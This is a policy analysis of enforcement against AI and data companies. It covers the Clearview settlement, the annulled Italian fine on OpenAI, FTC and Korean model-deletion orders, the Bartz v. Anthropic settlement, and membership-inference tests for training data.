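American courts can reach Clearview, but it cannot afford what it might owe. After the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, people across the United States sued it. The strongest claims came from Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act sets damages at $1,000 when a company was merely careless and at $5,000 when it acted recklessly or on purpose. Facebook had settled a case under the same law for $650 million. The mediator in the Clearview case, a retired judge who had seen its accounts, said it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions.

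The two sides therefore agreed that the people in Clearview's database would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it went public or someone bought it. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval, provided he did so by the end of September 2027. Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The company accepted no new limits on its business. All eight of the original class representatives refused the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others.

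A district judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit overturned that approval on 13 July 2026 in *In re: Clearview AI* (2026). The deal gave each Illinois resident ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, yet nobody had negotiated solely for the people who got one share. The judges saw no inherent problem with the stake or with the lack of an order to stop the scraping. They noted that the alternative carried a substantial risk of bankruptcy, which might have left the victims with nothing.

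Two objectors argued that the deal tied the victims' compensation to the growth of the business they had sued to stop. The court called the argument thoughtful but gave it little weight because the objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. The case has gone back to the district court, so this settlement has produced no payment either.

### OpenAI and the lead-authority rule

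Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, after a data breach at OpenAI on 20 March. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and added an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations, and the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them.

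Only the Garante reached a final decision. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without a legal basis, explained its processing poorly, failed to report the breach to the authority, lacked age checks and failed to run an information campaign required by an earlier order.

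OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court examined only the first ground, that the Garante had no power to decide the case.

When a company handles data across several EU countries, the GDPR puts a lead authority in charge of enforcement, the one in the country where the company has its main European base. Authorities in the other countries can contribute to its decision but generally cannot impose their own. This rule, known as the one-stop shop, spares companies parallel investigations and contradictory orders. It does not cover companies with no EU establishment, so any national authority can act against them, and four EU countries could each fine Clearview.

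OpenAI gained an EU establishment while the Garante was working on its case. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, and on 15 February the Irish DPC formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment. The Garante fined OpenAI almost nine months later.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before 15 February 2024, and it sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains why the court disagreed. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority when a company gains a main establishment during an investigation. The opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, which the Garante read as excluding finished ones, but the court read "mainly" as showing that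 the opinion covers both. The Garante could have kept the case only if it had issued its final decision before the DPC recognised the subsidiary.

The judges also objected that, under the Garante's approach, a court would first have to examine what a company had done, and whether it was still doing it, to determine which authority could examine the matter. The exceptions to the rule, for purely local cases and urgent temporary measures, did not apply. Having found that the Garante lacked the power to act, the court did not decide whether the training was legal.

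The allegations against OpenAI therefore remain open, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can take them up. On 19 March 2026 the Garante said it could not yet decide whether to appeal because the court had not published its reasons. On 17 June, lawyers at ADVANT Nctm wrote that the DPC would presumably deal with the allegations, and they did not mention an appeal.

Under the ruling, a foreign developer under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office in another EU country and getting that country's authority to recognise it before the first authority decides. OpenAI may well have had ordinary business reasons for choosing Ireland, and the other national authorities handed over their files without contesting the transfer. But they did so about a year after starting their investigations, and by March 2026 neither they nor the DPC had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's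 launch. Fines on developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act avoid this problem because the European Commission imposes them.

Courts can overturn a fine even when the right authority imposed it. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine that Luxembourg's authority had imposed on Amazon in 2021 over targeted advertising. The judges largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the authority had not properly assessed fault or whether the amount was proportionate.

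### What the fines are worth as a deterrent

A company that cares only about money would compare what it gains from hidden collection with what it expects to lose:

expected cost = chance of detection × fine × share collected

A fine that a court annuls counts as uncollected. Clearview was caught, and its EU fines came to about $105 million at the 2024 exchange rate, but none of that money has been collected, so the fines have cost the company nothing.

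Suppose Clearview had expected regulators to collect every fine in full, but had put its chance of getting caught at one in two. Its expected cost would have been about $52 million. The company's value of $225 million is a rough ceiling on what it gained, because the face database is the core of its business. To outweigh that gain at the same odds, the fines would have had to reach $450 million, which is twice what the company was worth and more than any regulator could collect. A company can lose no more than it has, so a fine alone cannot make the gamble unprofitable if everything the company has comes from unlawful data and it might escape detection.

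This calculation is too harsh on the European fines, because Europeans' faces make up only part of the database. Clearview has no declared customers in the EU, so those faces may well be worth less to it than $105 million. The European authorities probably set their fines high enough to deter, but they lacked a way to collect them.

Deterrence failed for different reasons in other cases. OkCupid's expected fine was zero because the FTC could not fine a first violation. Scatter Lab's fine of $92,900 was about 15 cents for each of the 600,000 people whose messages it used, whereas the Illinois law starts at $1,000 a person. Even if Scatter Lab had been certain of getting caught and paying in full, the fine would have deterred it only if it had valued each person's messages at less than 15 cents.

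Unlike Clearview, frontier developers have the money to pay fines, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin. If a developer faces the GDPR's maximum fine of 4% of turnover, and expects a 50% chance of detection and a 50% chance that the fine survives in court, its expected fine is 1% of turnover. These odds are guesses, since nobody knows how much hidden collection goes undetected. A model trained without web text would be much worse, so the unlawfully collected data could easily add more than 1% to a developer's sales. Italy's €15 million fine equals 4% of a turnover of only €375 million.

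Larger fines would not necessarily fix this. Regulators cannot collect more than a small company can pay, and a larger fine gives a rich company more reason to appeal. Amazon's lawyers won on the question of whether the regulator had justified the amount. Regulators might gain more by ensuring that the fines they already impose survive in court.

### Reputation, lost markets and precedent

Penalties may have an effect even when they go unpaid. Silicon UK's *Clearview AI Fined £7.5m Over Facial Recognition Data* accepts that the fines are hard to enforce but argues that they strictly limit Clearview's ability to sell outside the United States. The company did lose markets, including the UK, where its customers had included the Metropolitan Police, the Ministry of Defence and the National Crime Agency, according to TechSpot's *UK privacy watchdog fines Clearview £7.5 million and orders database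 purge*. Clearview had left the UK before the ICO fined it, so publicity and the investigation probably did more than the penalty. But the unpaid fines may keep it out of the EU, because the authorities could try to collect from any money it earned there.

Losing those customers did not stop the collection. Solomon found that Clearview still appeared to be exploiting Europeans' data in 2025, and its database is about twenty times the size the company claimed in 2021. A frontier developer shut out of a country could likewise keep copying that country's websites and sell the resulting model elsewhere.

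American states have had more success without fining Clearview. The Seventh Circuit noted that when California and Virginia passed new biometric privacy laws, the company let residents opt out or stopped doing business there. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union barred it from giving private companies access to the database unless it complied with the Illinois law. These rules apply to a company where it operates, and a court there can punish it for breaking them.

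The evidence that reputation matters is weaker. Clearview was worth $225 million after Italy, Greece and France had fined it, and its remaining customers are government agencies, which may care less about its image than consumers would.

OpenAI's case better supports the idea that pressure works without a fine. The company wanted the Italian market and changed ChatGPT within weeks of losing access to it. The Garante later also banned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose developer failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements. Ireland's regulator has obtained changes from AI developers through talks and court action without fining them. But OpenAI's changes, which were a privacy notice, an opt-out and an age check, did nothing about the text it had already used for training.

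A case can set a precedent even if the fine is never paid. The Upper Tribunal's broad reading of monitoring will guide later British cases unless the Court of Appeal overturns it, and the Luxembourg court largely confirmed Amazon's violations even though it cancelled the penalty. The Rome judgment settles which authority may act against OpenAI, but it sets no precedent on the Garante's most important allegation, which concerned whether a developer may train on personal data from the web.

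## What happens when a regulator orders a model deleted?

A fine lets a company keep whatever it built from the data, so since 2019 the FTC has ordered at least seven companies to destroy models as well as data, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. South Korea's PIPC gave the payments company Alipay a similar order in January 2025. The public knows little about compliance, and that information comes from the companies themselves.

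### Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum

The FTC first used model deletion as a remedy against Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained millions of Facebook users' data through a survey app. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic working with the company, trained an algorithm on people's survey answers and Facebook likes to predict personality from likes alone. He could then score the respondents' friends, who had never taken the survey.

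The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to destroy the data and all work product that came from it "in whole or in part", including algorithms and equations. The company had ten days after the order took effect to do this, and thirty days to confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If an authority such as Britain's ICO was holding the material, the ten days would begin when the authority returned it.

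Commissioner Phillips explained in *Opinion of the Commission* that Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, so the FTC treated the allegations as fact.

An earlier attempt to have the data deleted had failed. In December 2015 Facebook demanded that everyone involved erase it, and Kogan and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica certified that they had. But Phillips found that other people or companies still held the data or models based on it. The FTC therefore required Cambridge Analytica to list everyone who had received the data or anything derived from it. Its settlements with Kogan and the company's former chief executive required them to destroy the data and the algorithms. Anyone else who had a copy and was not acting with these parties had no duty to delete it.

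The next order, against Everalbum, supplied the wording that later orders copied. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and sold face-recognition software to businesses under the name Paravision. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to apply face recognition to users' photos only if they switched the feature on. But the feature was on by default, with no way to switch it off, for everyone outside the EU and three American states. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, pointed out that those states, Illinois, Texas and Washington, had passed laws on facial recognition and biometric data.

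The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using the faces and other biometric information of Ever's users. The company had thirty days to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and ninety days to delete the models, along with the numerical descriptions of the faces of users who had not consented. It had to confirm each deletion in a separate sworn statement.

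The order became final in May 2021. A year later the company, which had renamed itself Paravision, reported in a single sentence that it had "timely submitted written statements" confirming the deletions. It had closed the Ever app before the order, and it told the FTC that the software it was now selling was not trained on Ever's photos. It trained that software on public datasets, pictures of employees who had agreed in writing, and images from foreign suppliers contractually required to get consent. The company still described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world. Its business survived the deletion, and outsiders still had to trust that its suppliers had obtained consent.

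The FTC published this report because an advocacy group asked for it. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*, members of the public would otherwise have had to file freedom-of-information requests. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* treats the report as evidence that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report is the company's own account, but it carries more weight than the certificates Facebook received, because a false statement to the FTC could lead to a perjury charge and civil penalties. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff who consented.

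### From unlawful collection to harmful use

The FTC first used the remedy under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in March 2022. The act requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting personal data online from children under 13. Kurbo, a weight-management app from the company formerly called Weight Watchers, had collected health information from children as young as eight, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The company had ninety days to destroy any models developed "in whole or in part" from the children's data and to swear that it had done so, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). It also paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million, whereas Everalbum, like OkCupid, had paid nothing.

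Edmodo, an online platform for schools, accepted nearly identical wording in May 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) covers models developed from the data of children under 13 whose parents or schools had not given proper permission. Neither definition names a particular model, so a company that had never trained a model on the children's data could comply without deleting anything. The number of orders is therefore a poor guide to how many models companies have destroyed.

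These companies had gathered data unlawfully, whereas the FTC's case against Ring, Amazon's home-security camera company, alleged that employees and contractors had unlawfully reviewed videos that customers had chosen to record. The settlement, which a court entered as an order in June 2023, required Ring to delete the recordings that staff had watched and labelled for research and development, along with any models or algorithms developed from that work. Ring also paid $5.8 million, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring*.

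The FTC treated Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, differently in a companion settlement. Amazon had to delete certain voice recordings, location data and inactive child accounts, and could no longer train its algorithms on them, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023). But it did not have to delete algorithms it had already trained. The FTC may have avoided this because deleting software that learns from very many households is a much bigger step than deleting a model built from a set of labelled videos, or it may simply have settled for what Amazon would accept.

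In December 2023 the FTC extended the remedy to a company accused of using a model harmfully. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had run face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, false matches led to extra surveillance, store bans and police reports, and the system misidentified people in a discriminatory way. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos it had used or collected with the system and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", as Mintz reports. It also had to tell outside companies that had received the pictures to delete them and anything they had built from them.

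This remedy was poorly suited to the harm. Rite Aid had obtained the system from an outside supplier, and the order covered models trained on pictures from Rite Aid's stores. If the supplier had trained its software on other pictures, it could keep the model that made the mistakes and sell it to other shops. A separate five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition for surveillance probably did more to protect its customers.

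Margot Kaminski's 2025 review of legal scholarship, published in the online journal Jotwell, names one later order, from 2024. It required Avast, an antivirus company that had sold records of its users' web browsing, to delete the products and algorithms its subsidiary had derived from those records.

### Kakao Pay, Apple and Alipay

In South Korea's case, Kakao Pay was the source of the data, Alipay built the model and Apple used the results. Kakao Pay customers can pay with their wallet in Apple's App Store. Apple hired Alipay to connect the two systems and to calculate a "non-sufficient funds" score for each Kakao Pay user, which estimated whether the person had enough money to cover their purchases. Apple used the scores to decide whether to approve payments and whether to bill purchases singly or in batches.

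According to PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on all its users, about 16 million people, three times between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the model. The data covered 24 kinds of information, including scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of payments and transfers each person had made in the previous week. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day so that Alipay could calculate scores and update the model, bringing the total number of people affected to about 40 million. Kakao Pay included data on Android users even though Apple customers were less than a fifth of those who had registered Kakao Pay as a payment method.

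On 22 January 2025 the PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million), or about 10 cents per user. It fined Apple 2.4 billion won ($1.68 million) because Apple had not told users that Alipay was processing their data abroad. Alipay paid no fine, but the PIPC ordered it to destroy the scoring model because Alipay had built it from data that Kakao Pay had transferred unlawfully. The Korean privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, writing for IAPP, contrasted the order with Europe, where data protection authorities had so far focused on the underlying data.

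The order may have had little effect on Alipay. Kakao Pay was the only Korean payment method on Apple accounts that Alipay scored in this way, and Kakao Pay had stopped its daily transfers eight months before the order. The model was probably of little use by January 2025.

Kakao Pay challenged its sanctions in court, arguing that it had merely outsourced the calculation of the scores to Alipay and had scrambled the data first. Korean law requires consent when a company gives personal data to a third party for that party's own purposes, but not when it gives the data to a contractor. On 11 June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed all of Kakao Pay's claims. Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that the judges saw Alipay as Apple's contractor, so Kakao Pay had in effect transferred its users' data to Apple.

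According to Sung (2026) in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, the court also held that users' consent to the use of their data for identification, authentication and billing did not cover transferring the data abroad or using it for scoring. The PIPC had reasoned similarly about Scatter Lab's terms of service.

Kakao Pay has appealed, according to *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized… Fintech Industry on Edge* (Kang, 2026). The financial regulator has notified the company of a further fine of about 13 billion won over the same transfers, and the police are investigating. Financial companies worry that, under the ruling, much ordinary outsourcing, including work on AI models, could count as transfers that need consent.

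The lawsuit tested whether the transfers were lawful, not whether the PIPC can make a company destroy a model, because Kakao Pay was contesting its own penalties and the order to Alipay was separate. It is also unclear whether Alipay obeyed. The PIPC announced no deadline or method of checking, and press coverage of the dispute up to July 2026 does not mention the model's destruction. If Alipay did destroy it and Kakao Pay wins its appeal, refunding the fine would not restore the model.

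### The legal footing in the United States

American courts have hardly tested the FTC's power to order model deletion, because almost every company has agreed to it. Everalbum and Edmodo neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and both gave up the right to challenge their orders. Cambridge Analytica lost by default. Judges approved several of the settlements, including Ring's, but neither side in a settlement argues that the order is unlawful.

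The FTC Act lets the Commission order a company to stop an unfair or deceptive practice, and Supreme Court decisions allow orders broad enough to prevent similar practices. Phillips relied on these decisions in the Cambridge Analytica opinion, but when he discussed the destruction of algorithms, he only described what the company had to do. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a commissioner who championed the remedy, based it on the FTC's power "to order relief reasonably tailored to the violation", as Mintz quotes her.

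A developer with money for lawyers could challenge that legal basis by arguing that destroying an entire model is not reasonably tailored to a violation that affected a small part of the training corpus. It could also cite *AMG Capital Management*, a 2021 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money a company has already made. The developer could then argue that taking away a valuable model is much the same as taking away past profits.

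The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend, though one of the remedy's main critics, answers this second argument in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025). He argues that "disgorgement" is the wrong name because deletion changes what a company may do from now on and transfers no money, so a court could order it as an ordinary injunction even after *AMG*. Copyright law gives courts clearer authority, because the statute expressly allows them to order the destruction of articles used to reproduce unlawful copies. An author whose book a developer copied may therefore have a stronger legal basis for seeking a model's destruction than the FTC would.

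In 2023 an FTC privacy official, Ben Wiseman, called model deletion a "significant part" of the agency's AI strategy, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*. The agency's leadership has since changed, and its March 2026 settlement with OkCupid is the best indication of its current attitude. As in the Everalbum case, users' photos were used to train face recognition, but the order did not require any deletion.

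The OkCupid order is weak evidence that the FTC has abandoned the remedy, because Clarifai, which held the models, was not a defendant. The remedy has also had bipartisan support. A Republican chaired the Commission when it issued the Cambridge Analytica order, and the commissioners approved the final Everalbum settlement 4–0.

### Should a company lose the whole model?

Supporters of deletion orders argue that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. Chopra contrasted the Everalbum order with the FTC's 2019 settlements with Google, over YouTube, and with Facebook. Both companies paid penalties but kept technologies they had improved with unlawfully obtained data. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser, told CyberScoop that fines mean little to the largest companies because "the data and the models are where the money is".

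In the same article, Ben Winters, then at the privacy group EPIC, argued that the threat of deletion encourages companies to keep careful records, because a company that cannot show which data went into which model risks having to delete more than it otherwise would. This incentive could work even if regulators rarely ordered deletion, as long as companies believed they might.

In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) objects that the FTC's wording creates what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any unlawful data makes the whole model subject to deletion, however little it contributed. He considers this disproportionate for large language models trained on immense corpora, and cites the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI as a case where deletion would probably be unlawful. He proposes that courts first ask how much of a model's value came from the unlawful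 data. If the share is small, they could still order deletion after weighing how culpable the company was, the hardship on each side and whether a milder remedy would work.

Kaminski sees a difficulty with this test. Privacy harms are hard to price, and deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to price them. A court that had to calculate how much unlawful data contributed to a model's value would face a similar valuation problem. Wilf-Townsend would presumably answer that a rough estimate is better than ignoring proportion altogether. A rough estimate would have been enough in the Alipay case, where all the Korean user data came from unlawful transfers.

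The legal scholar Christina Lee argues that the FTC has merged two remedies. In cases like Everalbum's, deletion takes away the product of unlawfully obtained data. In cases like Rite Aid's, it works more like a product recall, which removes something dangerous from the market whether or not its maker did anything wrong. Regulators can usually choose among recall measures such as warning labels, repairs, refunds and a halt to production, whereas deletion is all or nothing. Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss less drastic options, such as injunctions, further training and filtering a model's output.

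Lee also objects that deletion can harm the wrong party. Several companies may contribute to one AI system, so the company that broke the law may not own the model, as OkCupid did not own Clarifai's. Customers who did nothing wrong may also depend on the model. Supporters can reply that the company holding the model is often the one that profits from the breach, and that a regulator can punish the data's source separately, as the PIPC did when it fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. Lee accepts that deletion may be right when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great.

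Each side's argument is sound for the cases it has in mind. Forfeiture is easy to justify against a company like Everalbum, which allegedly deceived its own users and trained its software on their photos. It is much harder to justify against a frontier developer, where unlawful data may be a tiny share of the corpus. But frontier developers can also most easily afford to pay a fine and carry on.

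### What the deleted models had in common

| Order | Source of the data | Models covered | Who held them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | One Facebook app | Personality-scoring algorithms | A bankrupt consultancy and its partners |
| Everalbum, 2021 | One photo app | Face recognition | The app's owner |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | One children's app | Any built from the children's data | The app's owner |
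| Edmodo, 2023 | One school platform | Any built from data collected without permission | The platform's owner |
| Ring, 2023 | Videos that staff reviewed | Any built from that review | The camera company |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Cameras in its stores | Any built from the pictures | Rite Aid and recipients of the pictures |
| Alipay, 2025 | One mobile wallet | Payment-risk scores | Apple's contractor |

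The regulators did not publish the size of these models, but the ones they described each did a single job, such as matching faces or predicting whether a payment would fail. Deleting one did not disrupt thousands of other businesses. One company usually controlled both the data and the model, so the regulator knew which company should receive the order.

The data was also easy to identify because it came from a named app, platform or set of cameras, and in most cases the company had accounts that linked records to people. A regulator could specify which models to destroy by naming the source, and the company could work out which models had used its data.

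A frontier model differs in all these respects. It does many jobs, other companies build products on it, and much of its corpus comes from web pages that aren't tied to user accounts. If a developer had unlawfully collected 100,000 tokens of a 10-trillion-token corpus, the unlawful share would be one part in 100 million. Under the "in whole or in part" wording, the developer would still have to delete the model.

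A deletion order could also extend to a model's successors. The Cambridge Analytica order covered anything that originated even partly from the Facebook data. If an order with the same wording applied to unlawful data in GPT-5.4's corpus, a literal reading would require OpenAI to delete GPT-6 Astra too, because GPT-5.4 wrote some of Astra's training text. This would be true even if OpenAI had removed the unlawful data before training Astra. No court has had to decide whether such a broad order would be reasonably tailored to the violation.

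## How can anyone prove what a finished model was trained on?

A regulator that orders a company to delete a model must first know what it was trained on. With Everalbum this was easy, because the company's own app had supplied the photos. With a frontier model, a court can make the developer hand over its records, or an outsider can test the finished model for traces of a particular text. So far the records have had much more effect. They led Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case.

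### How Bartz v. Anthropic exposed the pirate libraries

In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in a federal court in California. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side must give the other relevant documents, answer written questions and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. The public first learned through this lawsuit that Anthropic had taken books from two pirate libraries, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms.

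The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic acquired books. In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. That June he took at least five million copies from the library LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another, PiLiMi. Anthropic could have bought books, but chief executive Dario Amodei wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, but it kept them. In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, many of them used, and paid contractors to cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

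The *Order on Class Certification* records that Mann copied LibGen with BitTorrent, which fetches files from other users' computers, so publishers had no server logs of the downloads. Measuring traffic from outside can reveal a disguised crawler, but it would almost certainly have missed this copying.

The authors' lawyers obtained emails, testimony and the downloaded files. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs, so an expert could count the copies of a single book. Anthropic had five pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. Books3 had only file names, which usually identified the book.

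Discovery was much less successful at showing which books had trained which model. *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that Anthropic had a spreadsheet of the data mixtures used for its models, called the Tokens Formula Log. Anthropic gave the spreadsheet to the authors suing it, then took it back in April 2025. It also said that it had copied the books so many times during training that even estimating the number of copies was impractical.

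Judge William Alsup held these gaps against Anthropic because the company knew what it had copied and had to prove its defence. From the available evidence, he found that it had trained various models on portions of all three pirated collections. Later that summer he wrote that Anthropic "has refused to come clean" about which pirated works it had used, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*.

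### The ruling and the settlement

Alsup ruled in June 2025 on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the work's market. Alsup applied this test separately to each thing Anthropic had done with the books.

Alsup ruled that training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative" because the models produced new text. He assumed, as the plaintiffs claimed, that the models had memorised much of their training text, but the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy. He also ruled that scanning the printed books was fair use, since Anthropic had bought each one and the digital copy replaced it.

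Keeping the pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic had built a permanent library of books it could have bought, and it kept them even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup doubted that any company could justify downloading from a pirate site by a lawful later use, although he did not need to decide that. Anthropic's liability came from how it had obtained and stored the books, so the authors could prove it without showing that any of the books had been used to train a commercial model.

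A trial on damages was due to begin in December 2025. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, and Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) put the possible total in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled in August 2025. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), it pays $1.5 billion plus interest in four instalments, or about $3,000 for each book, before lawyers' fees and costs.

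The settlement's final list has 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). That is about 7% of the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. Many of the others were duplicates, but the settlement also excludes books whose owners had not registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. It excludes Books3 too, perhaps partly because that collection was harder to match to owners.

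Anthropic must destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies that came from them, within thirty days of the final judgment. It must confirm the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. It can keep its scans of printed books. It can also keep the pirated files for as long as the law requires it to preserve evidence. That may be some time, because several authors and publishers who left the settlement are still suing.

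The agreement does not require Anthropic to delete any model. This clause covers files and copies, whereas the FTC's orders against Everalbum and others covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the data. An author could argue that a model that has memorised a pirated book is a copy. Anthropic avoided that dispute by stating in the agreement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released large language models. This is compatible with Alsup's findings if the models it trained on those books stayed inside the company. But the statement is Anthropic's own and does not mention Books3. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* described the use of the files in training as unclear.

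The settlement covers only what Anthropic did up to 25 August 2025. It does not license future training, and authors can still sue over anything a model writes.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. She cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101 million, and two law firms she left out of the award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. In September both sides agreed that the settlement had taken effect, barring a late appeal, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).

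The first payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports payments of $2,203.56 a book for nearly 450,000 books. That is about 70% of the award, and owners will get the rest after Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund, due by September 2027. Unlike the European fines on Clearview and OpenAI, this penalty has reached the people it was meant for.

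### Discovery in other suits

Discovery exposed similar downloads at Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by book authors. In internal messages made public in early 2025, one engineer had written that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". The authors' lawyers calculated that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes through Anna's Archive, a site that indexes pirate libraries. Yet in June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence before him, because the authors had not shown that it harmed the market for their books. He left open a claim that Meta had passed pirated files to other users while downloading.

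Evidence from one suit can also help the next. Music publishers led by Concord were already suing Anthropic over song lyrics when they learned from Alsup's ruling about the company's use of BitTorrent. The court ordered Anthropic to give them its unredacted Bartz briefs and the text and catalogues of both pirate libraries by 11 September 2025.

But a developer may no longer have the data. OpenAI trained on two collections called Books1 and Books2 and later destroyed them, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The scope of discovery can also limit what plaintiffs learn. Plaintiffs suing Google say it refused to show them data from later stages of training, arguing that their case was only about pre-training, the first and longest stage.

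Only someone whose lawsuit survives its early stages gets discovery, and the public sees only what the judge unseals. Some filings in the Bartz case stayed secret until January 2026. A person who suspects that a developer trained on their blog has no access to this material and must look for evidence in the model itself.

### Membership inference

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Its loss on the text measures how badly it predicted them:

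loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts in its corpus, so an unusually low loss on a text suggests but does not prove that the model was trained on it. A model can also easily predict a standard legal notice or a cliché without having been trained on that particular example.

Membership inference tries to correct for this by estimating the loss a model would have on the text if it had never seen it. In the strongest version, researchers train many smaller "reference" models, some with the text and some without. If the suspect model's loss looks much more like the losses of the models that saw the text, the test classifies the text as part of the training corpus.

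Researchers usually measure a test of whether a text was in a model's training corpus by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random text from the corpus above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All the models had been trained on a public corpus, so the researchers knew which texts were in it. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing.

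Those tests took fairly little compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a more compute-intensive version, training reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions.

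This is probably because an ordinary web page usually appears once or a few times among trillions of training tokens, so it changes the model's predictions very little. Frontier models are trained on far larger corpora than the models in these experiments, so a single page should be even harder to detect. But texts that are repeated many times across the web are easier to detect.

When few of the suspected texts are in the training corpus, most of those a weak test flags can be false positives. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 articles, of which a developer used 100. If the test catches 10% of the articles in the corpus and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 10 articles correctly and 99 wrongly. Only about one flagged article in eleven would be in the corpus.

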